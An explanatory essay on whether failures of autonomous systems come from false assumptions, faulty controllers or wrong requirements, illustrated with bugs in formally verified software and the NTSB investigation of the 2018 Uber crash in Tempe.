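# How often failures of autonomous systems come from false assumptions rather than faulty controllers

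## What a safety guarantee promises and how it can fail

A safety guarantee is a claim that a system will behave safely as long as certain assumptions hold. Engineers make such claims, with varying formality, about aircraft autopilots, self-driving cars, industrial robots and the software inside them. Each of these machines has a controller, which chooses actions based on an estimate of the situation, and much of safety engineering goes into showing that the controller meets its requirements. If the machine still injures someone or breaks down, the fault may lie in the controller or in something the designers assumed, for instance that the road would be dry or that nobody would enter a robot's enclosure while the arm was moving.

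The proportion of failures that come from false assumptions rather than faulty controllers determines how much a better controller can achieve. Testing and mathematical proof can remove a programming error, but they cannot make a road dry when the controller's design assumes it is. Some researchers now want formal safety guarantees for AI systems too, and the value of those guarantees depends on the same proportion. Accident investigations, recall notices, injury statistics and bug reports contain evidence about this proportion, but their categories differ, so comparing them requires a common vocabulary and a single rule for sorting cases.

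### The form of a guarantee

The computer scientist John Rushby has written the claim in a compact form. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, was concerned with assurance cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The steps of such an argument could be theorems of this kind:

A1, ..., An, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a written statement of what the system must do or never do. S is a description of the system or its design, exact enough to reason about. A1 to An are the assumptions, which are statements about the world, the sensors, the hardware or other people that are taken as true in the argument without proof. The symbol ⊢ means "proves", so anyone who accepts everything to the left of it can derive R by logic alone.

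Rushby preferred the theorem form to a looser scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which a claim carries a qualifier such as "presumably" or "probably". The theorem form places the doubt in the list of assumptions instead. People can then examine each assumption separately, and a theorem prover (a program for checking logical derivations) can verify that the claim follows from them.

For example, a car drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the maximum speed its controller S allows. The requirement R is that the car stops before it reaches any stationary obstacle in its lane. S commands full braking within 0.5 s of the sensors reporting an obstacle. Assumption A1 is that the sensors report every obstacle at a distance of at least 30 m, and assumption A2 is that the road gives the tyres enough grip to slow the car at 6 m/s².

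In the half second before the brakes act, the car covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, here 225/12 = 18.75 m. The total is 26.25 m, so the car stops 3.75 m short of the obstacle, and R follows.

Now suppose it rains and the road allows braking at only 3 m/s². The braking distance doubles to 37.5 m, and the car needs 45 m in all to stop. It reaches the obstacle after 30 m, still moving at about 9.5 m/s. The proof is still valid, but A2 was false, so the theorem does not apply to this road. The controller did nothing wrong, since it braked on time and as hard as it could.

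The same thing happens in pure software. Daniel Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, recounts how the programmer Joshua Bloch received a bug report about his code for binary search, a standard way to find an entry in a sorted list. Jon Bentley and others had proved the algorithm correct many years earlier. The code failed when the sum of two positions in the list exceeded the largest whole number the computer could represent. Jackson writes that the proof "wasn't wrong in a technical sense". It assumed no such overflow would occur, which was reasonable while computer memories were too small to hold a list that long.

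A false assumption does not always lead to a failure. The wet road does no harm on a trip with no obstacles, and Rushby notes more generally that an assumption may be irrelevant to what the system is doing at the time. Failure records therefore include only the false assumptions that contributed to a failure, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

### World, requirement and machine

Every guarantee about a physical machine depends on assumptions. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, explained why using the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo entrance. They separated the environment (the turnstile mechanism and the visitors) from the machine (the small computer that controls the lock). They avoided the word "system" because people use it for the machine alone, for the machine with its immediate surroundings, and for everything including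 the users.

The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. This requirement concerns the environment, but the computer receives no signal when somebody enters. It receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can send a signal to lock or unlock the barrier. The programmer therefore needs a specification, which describes what the machine should do using only the signals it shares with the environment and constrains only the signals it controls.

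A set of facts about turnstiles connects the specification to the requirement. Visitors must push the barrier before they can enter. After a lock signal, nobody can push it. Hydraulic damping keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. Given these facts, a computer that locks the barrier within 760 milliseconds of the last paid-for push will let nobody in free. Jackson and Zave derive the requirement, R, from the specification, S, together with the properties of the environment, E. This is Rushby's form with the single letter E in place of the list of As.

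Suppose the damper wears out, so that a second visitor can push after 500 milliseconds. The software may still wait 700 milliseconds before locking, as its specification allows, so the second visitor can walk in without paying even though the code contains no error.

Jackson and Zave also distinguished two grammatical moods: indicative statements describe what is true of the environment regardless of the machine, and optative statements describe what people want the machine to bring about. The assumptions of a guarantee are indicative and the requirement is optative. Engineers who write a requirement in terms of signals can lose sight of this distinction, because their statement of what they want then also contains an unstated belief about the world.

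An Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993 is the standard example. Its designers wanted to keep pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air. In Daniel Jackson's account, which he admits is simplified, the software met a requirement to disable reverse thrust unless it received pulses from turning wheels. Rain had covered the runway, so the aircraft aquaplaned and its wheels did not turn. The software disabled reverse thrust even though the aircraft was on the ground, and the aircraft overran the runway. Kang and Shaw (2024) report two dead and 56 injured in *tl;dr*, an essay on software engineering and AI. Jackson thinks that if the requirement had referred to being on the ground instead of to wheel pulses, someone might have questioned whether the two were equivalent.

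### Three kinds of failure and a test for them

If a guarantee has the form A1, ..., An, S ⊢ R, a failure can come from the assumptions, the controller or the requirement. In a *violated assumption*, the controller did what its designers required, but something the safety argument relied on was false, as with the car on the wet road. In a *broken guarantee*, the assumptions held but the controller did not meet its requirement. For example, if a software bug delays the braking command from 0.5 s to 1 s, the car needs 33.75 m to stop on a dry road and hits the obstacle at about 6.7 m/s.

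A *wrong requirement* is a failure in which the assumptions held and the controller met the requirement, but the required behaviour was unsafe. For example, the car detects an empty cardboard box on a fast road and stops abruptly in front of it, because R covers any stationary obstacle. A lorry then hits the car from behind.

An event counts as a broken guarantee if a perfect proof that the controller met its requirement would have prevented it. If such a proof would not have prevented the event but true assumptions would have, it counts as a violated assumption. If neither would have prevented it, the requirement is probably at fault.

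Both questions are counterfactual because most of the machines in the failure records had no formal proof of anything. The proof question requires the reader of an accident report to imagine a controller that never departs from its requirement, with everything else unchanged. No actual proof guarantees that much. Rushby points out on a web page at the research institute SRI International that formal verification shows only that one formal model is consistent with another. Other evidence must establish that the model matches the real implementation, that the verified version is the one in use and that the verification tools are sound. The word "perfect" in the question means that all of this is taken as given, but not the truth of the assumptions.

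In one incident that Rushby describes, a Boeing 777 made a series of wild excursions in flight near Perth, Australia, on 1 August 2005. The unit that supplies the autopilot with motion and air data had restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, but the restart algorithm allowed for at most one. Proving that the algorithm did what its designers intended would not have prevented the failure. The restart would presumably have worked if no more than one accelerometer had been faulty, so the failure came from a violated assumption. A runtime monitor, which checks assumptions during operation, could not readily have caught the violation, since faulty sensors are hard to detect.

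The other incident is harder to classify. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 bound for London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the healthier one was supposed to issue the commands. Both had known faults. The one rated healthier could not put its output onto the data bus, the shared line to the pumps, so its correct commands never arrived. The backup stayed off because the computers indicated that at least one of them had not failed.

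Rushby blames faulty requirements, but the design also relied on the assumption that whichever computer was in charge could communicate with the pumps. If that had been true, the fuel would have flowed. It seems fairest to code this event as both a violated assumption and a wrong requirement. Other events will have to remain undetermined because the published accounts leave out the information needed to tell whether an assumption was violated or a requirement was wrong.

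The assumption question could cover every bad requirement, because each one rests on at least one false belief, that the required behaviour is safe. An assumption therefore counts only if the argument from S to R depended on it. The argument that the fuel computers keep the engines supplied depends on the line to the pumps working. The argument that the car stops before the box does not depend on anything about the lorry behind, so the collision with the lorry still counts as a case of a wrong requirement.

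An assumption counts whether or not anyone wrote it down. Rushby remarks that when an unrecorded assumption is violated, the failure can look like a bug. Analysts who classify such failures as bugs will report more bugs and fewer false assumptions from the same events. This is one of several disputes over how to code causes that affect the totals.

### Where the system ends

The test depends on everyone agreeing on what S is. For these machines, people often don't agree, and the definition they choose changes the code.

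Kang and Shaw list what a self-driving car's control software must assume for anyone to show that the risk of collision is acceptably low. It must assume that the sensors capture the surroundings accurately, the steering and other mechanical parts work, the weather is good enough for clear camera images, and the driver is attentive and ready to take over from a faulty sensor. If any of these assumptions is false, they argue, a collision may follow however thoroughly engineers have tested or verified the software. They add that AI brings further assumptions, such as that the data a system receives in use will not drift away from the data it learned from.

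The list is right for the control software, but a passenger would see it differently because the sensors and steering are also parts of the car. If the perception software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow and the car does not brake, the passenger is unlikely to accept that the car worked properly and only an assumption was false.

Both views are defensible, depending on whether the boundary is narrow and encloses only the controller, or wide and encloses the whole machine, including its sensors and perception software. Everything inside the boundary is part of S, so a failure there is a failure of the guarantee, while anything outside can appear only among the assumptions. A missed pedestrian therefore violates an assumption under the narrow boundary but breaks the guarantee under the wide one. The events from the stopping example and the missed pedestrian are classified as follows.

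| Event | Narrow boundary | Wide boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Wet road allows 3 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² | Violated assumption | Violated assumption |
| Perception software misses a pedestrian | Violated assumption | Broken guarantee |
| Controller brakes half a second late | Broken guarantee | Broken guarantee |
| Car stops for an empty box and a lorry hits it | Wrong requirement | Wrong requirement |

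Only the row for perception errors (wrong or late information about what is around the machine) changes. These errors may well be common in self-driving cars, and if they are, that row determines the result.

There are engineering reasons for the narrow boundary. On the SRI International page, Rushby proposes splitting an autonomous system into a part that builds a model of the world, largely through machine learning, and a part that acts on the model. He assumes that the acting part is traditional software to which established assurance methods apply, and he calls this a big assumption. A proof about such a system would most naturally cover the acting part and take the model's accuracy as given. The narrow boundary is therefore the one to use when counting failures to see what such a proof would achieve.

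The wide boundary suits a regulator or a victim, who deals with the whole product. Daniel Jackson draws it wider still, to include human operators whenever safety depends on them, but he does not think assumptions can be eliminated entirely. An air traffic system cannot prevent a collision if a pilot is determined to hit another aircraft, and keeping aircraft far enough apart to rule that out would be prohibitively expensive.

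An analyst can therefore shift failures from one category to another by moving the boundary, without learning anything new about them. The percentage of failures that came from false assumptions has no definite meaning unless the analyst states which boundary was used. The later sections code their cases under both boundaries.

### Malfunction and insufficiency

The car industry makes a related distinction in two standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It covers both failed chips and programming errors. Its 2011 edition, since superseded, explicitly excluded nominal performance, ISO's term for how well a system does its job when nothing in it has gone wrong.

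That gap became serious once cars began to rely on cameras, radar and trained classifiers. According to *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), such systems can behave dangerously even when they have none of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. The function may be unable to perceive the environment correctly, or it may cope badly with variations in sensor input. ISO calls these weaknesses functional insufficiencies and divides them into insufficiencies of specification, where the function is inadequately described, and insufficiencies of performance, where it is inadequately implemented.

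The standard also states that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function to be safe. A guarantee that rests on ISO 26262 alone therefore includes the safety of the intended function among its assumptions (A in Rushby's notation). Much of ISO 21448 explains how to check whether that assumption is true.

Malfunction and insufficiency do not correspond directly to broken guarantee and violated assumption. A dead camera is a malfunction, but on the narrow boundary it violates the controller's assumption about its sensors. A missed pedestrian is an insufficiency of performance, and its code depends on which boundary is used. The stop in front of the cardboard box is an insufficiency of specification, coded as a wrong requirement. A record that sorts its cases by the two standards therefore needs recoding, case by case where possible.

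ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, the design errors that ISO 26262 already covers, but it separates the two because they need different countermeasures. The wording may change, since ISO lists the 2022 standard as due for revision, and the vocabulary part of ISO 26262 was back at the working-draft stage in March 2026.

### The hypothesis

In the 2008 paper, Rushby predicts, based on experience, that "the primary source of software failure will be violations of assumptions" under which people built and certified the software. Some violations would come from oversights, some from circumstances nobody anticipated, and others from what Rushby, after David Parnas, calls software aging, where the program stays the same while its environment changes.

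The prediction was about certified software in critical systems, especially on aircraft. Developers check such software against its requirements extremely carefully, so broken guarantees should be comparatively rare. It is unclear whether the prediction also holds for a prototype car on public roads or a factory robot.

Some early evidence partly supports this claim. Daniel Jackson cites Donald MacKenzie's analysis of fatal accidents that investigators attributed to software, in which coding errors accounted for only 3 per cent of the causes. But Jackson attributes most of the remainder to problems with requirements and usability, which are not necessarily violated assumptions.

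Rushby's later work raises the same difficulty. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) concluded from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. This appears to make wrong requirements the main source, whereas Rushby had named violated assumptions three years earlier.

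The two statements may agree more than they appear to. The 2011 paper distinguishes correct software, which meets its written requirements, from perfect software, which meets the requirements it should have had. The Warsaw software was correct but far from perfect, because of a false belief about wheels on wet runways. By the test above, that belief counts as a violated assumption, because the argument from wheel pulses to ground contact depended on it. We would have to examine the individual cases to learn how many of the improper requirements in the aviation record come from false beliefs of this kind.

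The hypothesis is that violated assumptions cause more failures of autonomous systems than either broken guarantees or wrong requirements. It extends a claim that Rushby made about certified software in 2008. The hypothesis is easier to support under the narrow boundary, where every perception error counts as a violated assumption. Under the wide boundary, it has to hold without counting those errors.

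## Bugs found in software that had been proved correct

Rushby's prediction concerned carefully checked software. The most thorough check is a machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies every step of the argument that the code meets its specification. Judging which failures a perfect proof would have prevented is easier for programs checked this way than for a car or a factory robot, because a real proof exists and researchers can examine the failures that occurred despite it.

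### The trusted computing base

A proof about a program applies to the running program only if many other things, called the trusted computing base, are right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) include the specification, the verification tools, the compiler and build system, and whatever the program runs on, such as libraries, the operating system and the hardware. "Trusted" means only that the proof relies on them. Most of them are among the assumptions A1 to An in Rushby's theorem, though the specification also contains the requirement R.

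Some researchers publish a list of what they trust without proof. The list in *Granite* (2026), a paper on verifying a processor, includes a contract of about 700 lines that defines what the processor should do and what information it may leak. It also includes models of the memory and the outside world, the core of the proof checker, and the program that translates the verified circuit into a standard hardware language. The processor design is not on the list because the proof covers it.

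### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues examined three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each with between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. All three keep copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. The servers exchange updates using protocols that are notoriously hard to program correctly. IronFleet and Verdi are meant to look to their users like a single reliable server. Chapar is meant to provide a weaker property called causal consistency, which means that anyone who can see the effect of an update can also see the update that caused it.

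The researchers read the code and documentation for hidden assumptions and disturbed the network and file system with a fuzzer, a program that generates unusual or hostile conditions. When they found a bug in one system, they checked whether it occurred in the others. They also looked specifically for errors in the protocols. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months of searching.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Typical consequence |
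|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code joining the verified part to the operating system) | 11 | Server crashes, hangs or returns wrong data |
| Verification tools | 3 | An incorrect program can pass as verified |
| Specification | 2 | The proof covers less than users expect |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

One of the shim bugs was in how Verdi's server received requests. Clients sent them over TCP, which delivers bytes in order but may deliver them in several pieces. The server called `recv`, an operating system function that returns whatever bytes have arrived so far. Verdi's programmers assumed that one call would return the whole request. If only the first part had arrived, the server tried to decode it as a complete request, failed and crashed. The remedy is to collect the bytes in a buffer until the request is complete.

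Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets, although the algorithms they implemented assumed a reliable network. Fonseca and colleagues constructed a case in which this goes wrong:

1. Client A stores the value "NA" under a key, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key.
3. The network delivers a duplicate of A's first update to the server that client C uses. The server checks only that it has already applied every update on which this one depends. It has, so it applies the old update again and overwrites "Request" with "NA".
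4. Client C reads "Reply" under the second key but "NA" under the first, so it has the answer without the question.

Chapar also did not resend lost packets, so an update in a lost packet never arrived, and later updates that depended on that update could wait forever.

Other shim bugs involved storage and memory rather than the network. Verdi's server deleted its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between destroyed both. Another Verdi server ran out of stack memory when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that overflowed came from verified code, but the proof did not cover memory use.

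The worst tool bug was in IronFleet's build program. It read the verifier's first message, which reported no errors, and stopped before the message that the prover had crashed. Any program then passed, including one that asserted something false. One of the specification bugs was that IronFleet's specification did not require its servers to filter out duplicate requests, although they did. The researchers disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the program still verified. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* mention a similar problem in the verified file system FSCQ, where one operation's specification did not match what some users expected.

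Fonseca and colleagues attribute all 16 bugs to false assumptions, but only the 11 shim bugs made a running server fail. The other five could have let a faulty program pass verification, though none had. All 11 shim bugs count as violated assumptions under the narrow boundary, drawn here around the verified code, but the eight in Verdi count as broken guarantees under the wide boundary, which encloses the whole server.

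The three bugs in Chapar are harder to classify. Its developers replied that Chapar guarantees causal consistency if the communication properties stated in their model hold. On that view, the bugs are violated assumptions under either boundary. But the developers chose UDP themselves, so a user who lost data might reasonably disagree.

### What the proofs prevented

Fonseca and colleagues tested whether the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems was meaningful by looking at four unverified systems in real use (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra). They sampled 555 confirmed bug reports from a single year and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since a bug survives in verified code only if a programmer makes a mistake and an error in the specification or the tools hides it.

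The proofs seem to have removed protocol bugs, which persist even in mature software. But the 12 protocol bugs were only about 2 per cent of the sample. Another 390 bugs were in data storage and management tools, which nobody had verified in any of the three prototypes. The benefit of a proof depends heavily on how much of the product it covers. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three, and the researchers found no shim bugs in it.

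Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the bug counts directly, because the verified systems were research prototypes and the others were large products with many users. They also cannot say how many bugs they missed. They focused on source code and specifications and left out the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifiers, so their figures may understate the bugs there.

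The result is also hard to apply to other machines. A proof removes broken guarantees, so the failures that remain in verified software are bound to come mostly from elsewhere. The 11 shim bugs are good evidence about what is left after a proof, but they are of little use for estimating the mix of failures in an unverified controller. These programs also have no sensors or bystanders, so a missed pedestrian could not appear in the record. Finding a bug also doesn't show that it would cause an accident. Verdi's stack overflow, for example, might never have occurred in ordinary use.

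### A verified compiler

Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for the processor, are a second test case, and one that has faced far more attempts to cause a failure. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) point out in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* that a program verified in its source language can still fail if the compiler mistranslates it. The compiler is therefore part of the trusted computing base unless someone verifies it too, as the developers of the C compiler CompCert did for most of its stages.

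In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers or compiler families with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs with exactly one correct meaning. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the rest was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code at some point.

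Six bugs found in CompCert silently produced wrong code. All were in the unverified front end, which reads the source program and prepares it for the verified stages. One made the compiled program get a comparison between −1 and a value of 0 or 1 wrong. The proof started from the front end's output and assumed that it matched the source. These bugs are therefore violated assumptions under the narrow boundary and broken guarantees under the wide one. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the verified part.

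In two other bugs, CompCert generated instructions containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The formal model of the processor set no limit on the number because the developers assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject one that was out of range. That assumption held: the assembler rejected the instructions, so no faulty program resulted.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's optimising stages, where all the other compilers they tested had some. They spent about six years of processor time on the search, and by early 2011 the version of CompCert under development was the only compiler in which their testing tool, Csmith, could find no wrong-code errors. They had designed Csmith mainly to find bugs in the optimising stages, so its failure to find any there is fairly strong evidence that the proof worked.

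### Proofs about protocols rather than programs

Many proofs concern a design on paper, and the products built from it may differ from the design or combine it with something else. A well-known case is WPA2, a standard for protecting Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, it agrees on a new key with the access point by exchanging four messages, called the 4-way handshake. The device then encrypts its data using the key and a packet number that increases with every packet. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) notes that researchers had proved that the handshake keeps the key secret, and that the encryption also had a security proof.

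*Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) describes the KRACK attack, in which an attacker positioned between a device and a Wi-Fi access point blocks the fourth message of the handshake that sets up their encryption key. By then the device has installed the key and may have started sending data. The access point has received no reply, so it sends the third message again. The device then installs the same key a second time and resets the packet number. Its next packets reuse numbers already used with this key, which can allow the attacker to decrypt them.

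Both proofs were correct. The key stayed secret, but the encryption protocol is secure only if a device never uses the same packet number twice with one key, and KRACK violated that assumption. For the standard as a whole, the flaw looks more like a wrong requirement, since devices that followed the standard were vulnerable. It went unnoticed for more than a decade. The official correction was incomplete, and Vanhoef and Piessens found a way around it for the key that an access point shares with all its devices.

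The formal verification company Galois argues in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* that the KRACK attack did not invalidate the proofs of WPA2's security, because the behaviour it exploits was deliberately left out of them. That is correct, but it would not have helped a Wi-Fi user who had heard that WPA2 was proved secure. Galois concedes that researchers are tempted to make such sweeping claims, and that bugs can go unnoticed where the claim goes beyond the theorem.

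The Raft protocol, which Verdi implements, has a verified design, but ordinary implementations of it can still have bugs. TW Lim and colleagues at Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, reported in 2026 that they had found bugs in every Raft implementation they tested. One was HashiCorp Raft, which is part of several widely used infrastructure tools. The published protocol assumes that a server finishes each operation before starting the next. To save time, HashiCorp's programmers processed heartbeats, the messages that show a leader is still active, in parallel with other operations. A heartbeat could then change the server's state halfway through another operation, and servers could end up recording different commands at the same position in their logs.

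The shortcut in HashiCorp's program violates an assumption of the theorem about Raft, but it counts as a broken guarantee for the program itself, because a proof of the code would have exposed it. Verdi's proof did cover its code, and Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs there.

### Verified code in 2026

Recent studies of verified code mostly fit the pattern from 2017, though they report more errors in specifications. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries maintained by Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, and four were in specifications and proofs. One of the nine, a byte-order error, caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

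Cryspen and Symbolic Software (Kobeissi's firm) publicly disagree about these findings. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, wrote for Cryspen that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) replies with three examples. In one, the program was correct, but the specification of a decompression step contained a constant copied from the neighbouring function. The specification therefore allowed zero to decompress to 832 instead of zero. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the build process, by default, accepted the relevant module without checking its proof.

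The arithmetic in that example is easy to confirm, whatever one thinks of the dispute. The example also raises the question of whether anyone has actually run the proof, which Fonseca and colleagues rarely had to ask. Both sides could be right about the program, since code can be correct even when its specification contains an error. But a proof against that specification would have been worth little.

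Bhargavan also gives figures for an older library, HACL*, which Firefox and Linux use. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified connecting code, which is about 1,800 lines long, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified sources. These figures come from a maker of the library, but they cover its deployment over a long period, which the 2017 study could not do.

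Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program, in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. They proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes how another AI agent attacked the program by running it about 105 million times with fuzzers. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that the unverified archive parser crashed on a file with a false size in its header.

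The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To reserve memory for an array, the runtime added 24 bytes to the requested size. If the request was close to the largest number the computer could represent, the sum wrapped around to a small number, much as in Bloch's binary search. The program then reserved too little memory and could write past the end of it. The clean result for lean-zip's own code is encouraging, but the theorem about compression may have contributed little to it, because Lean's type system already rules out many memory errors.

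As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more depends on the specifications. *Vero* (2026) introduces a benchmark for AI agents that build verified software and reports an audit of the benchmark's specifications, which found 38 defects across 9 of the 43 published tasks. The largest group in any one task was seven specifications that omitted an assumption about the inputs, so each stated as generally true something that held only for some inputs. These defects were found because they conflicted with the reference code. When the code contains the same mistake, the proof can succeed. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) gives the example of a designer who trusts the wrong component and writes that trust into the specification.

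Verification tools can still have bugs too. Fonseca and colleagues found the critical verifier bugs in auxiliary programs and error handling rather than in the core reasoning. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) demonstrated a bug that made Lean display a bogus, very short proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. If a bug like this let a faulty controller pass verification, the resulting failure would count as a broken guarantee.

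## Crash investigations of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars, unlike the verified programs, rely on sensors and share the road with other people. The most detailed evidence about their failures comes from investigations of individual crashes. The cars record what their sensors detected, how the software classified each object and which commands it sent, often to a tenth of a second. Investigators can use these records to establish whether a controller departed from its design or followed it using false information.

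Investigations can explain how a crash happened, but not what share of crashes happen the same way, because investigators choose severe or unusual cases. Before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the company's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind.

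Very few self-driving car crashes have been fully investigated. In the two best-documented crashes, in Tempe and San Francisco, investigators did not find that the controller had departed from its design. Two cases are too few to show that such departures are rare, because even if they caused half of all crashes, two crashes picked at random would both have other causes a quarter of the time.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

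The Tempe car was a Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system that Uber was still developing, and an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when a woman pushed her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

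| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
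| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency, but no braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm and plan to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's path from its class. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an object classed as "other" as stationary. An object's earlier positions could correct the prediction, but the software discarded them whenever the class changed. After each change it had only the woman's current position, which did not show that she was moving across the road.

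The software also did not assign pedestrians an expected destination unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still use a person's speed to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

By the time the software recognised an emergency, the car could not avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits. Uber had capped braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the system suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator at the start of that second. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision afterwards, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact.

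The car logged no sensor or system failures, and the NTSB describes the braking response as following the design. Under the narrow boundary, the controller therefore broke no guarantee, but its input misclassified what was in front of the car, which violated an assumption. Under the wide boundary, that misclassification is a broken guarantee.

A later test supports the view that the false account mattered most. In NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber says it replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software. That version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran the simulation itself and had changed several things at once, but braking that early would not have required the emergency rules.

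The braking rules probably made less difference. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any delay in the brakes, suggests that immediate braking within the limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. After the crash, Uber let braking increase faster, at up to 20 m/s³. With that limit, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

The rule against braking hard when a collision was unavoidable still looks like a wrong requirement. When a crash has several causes, a requirement is wrong if it would be unsafe even with everything else as the designers expected. This rule would be unsafe because someone can step out too late for even an attentive operator to avoid them, and harder braking would then reduce their injuries.

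### Leaving out people who jaywalk

The hardest factor to classify is that the system made no allowance for jaywalkers, people who cross away from a crosswalk. One could call this a negligent requirement rather than a false assumption, meaning that Uber decided to build a system that could not handle some pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators reported occasionally meeting people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained its operators to deal with them, so it is hard to believe that anyone at the company thought nobody would cross there.

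The Tempe crash arguably involved a false assumption, because a safety argument for the car would have had to rely on one. If the car was required to avoid hitting people, its prediction rules could meet that requirement only if pedestrians crossed at crosswalks or the software classified them steadily enough to predict their path from their speed. Neither was true of the woman the car hit. The argument would rely on a false assumption even if its author knew it was false, though that knowledge matters a great deal for blame.

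Violated assumption seems the better code under both boundaries. Even if Uber relied on the operator rather than the software to handle jaywalkers, its safety argument assumed that the operator would be watching the road, which was also false. Wrong requirement would be the better code only if Uber had written the requirement to exclude people away from crosswalks.

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. Uber restricted speed, road type and weather for its test, but the NTSB lists no restriction concerning pedestrians. The system's limitation with pedestrians was in its prediction software, so a person reading the list of permitted conditions would not have found it.

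The NTSB is not entirely consistent about why the software misclassified the woman. In one passage, it attributes the error to her crossing outside a crosswalk, which the design did not consider. In another, it treats object identification as a separate problem that is difficult for any automated driving system. If the first explanation is right, the misclassification resulted partly from the decision not to consider jaywalkers, and the two factors should not count as independent failures.

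### Drivers who were not watching

The operator in Tempe was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down for five seconds and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and concluded that this was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

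Uber's emergency design depended on an attentive operator, so her inattention violated an assumption of the safety argument. An analyst who relied on the probable cause alone would classify the crash as human error. The assumption counts as violated wherever the machine's boundary is drawn, because the operator is outside it either way.

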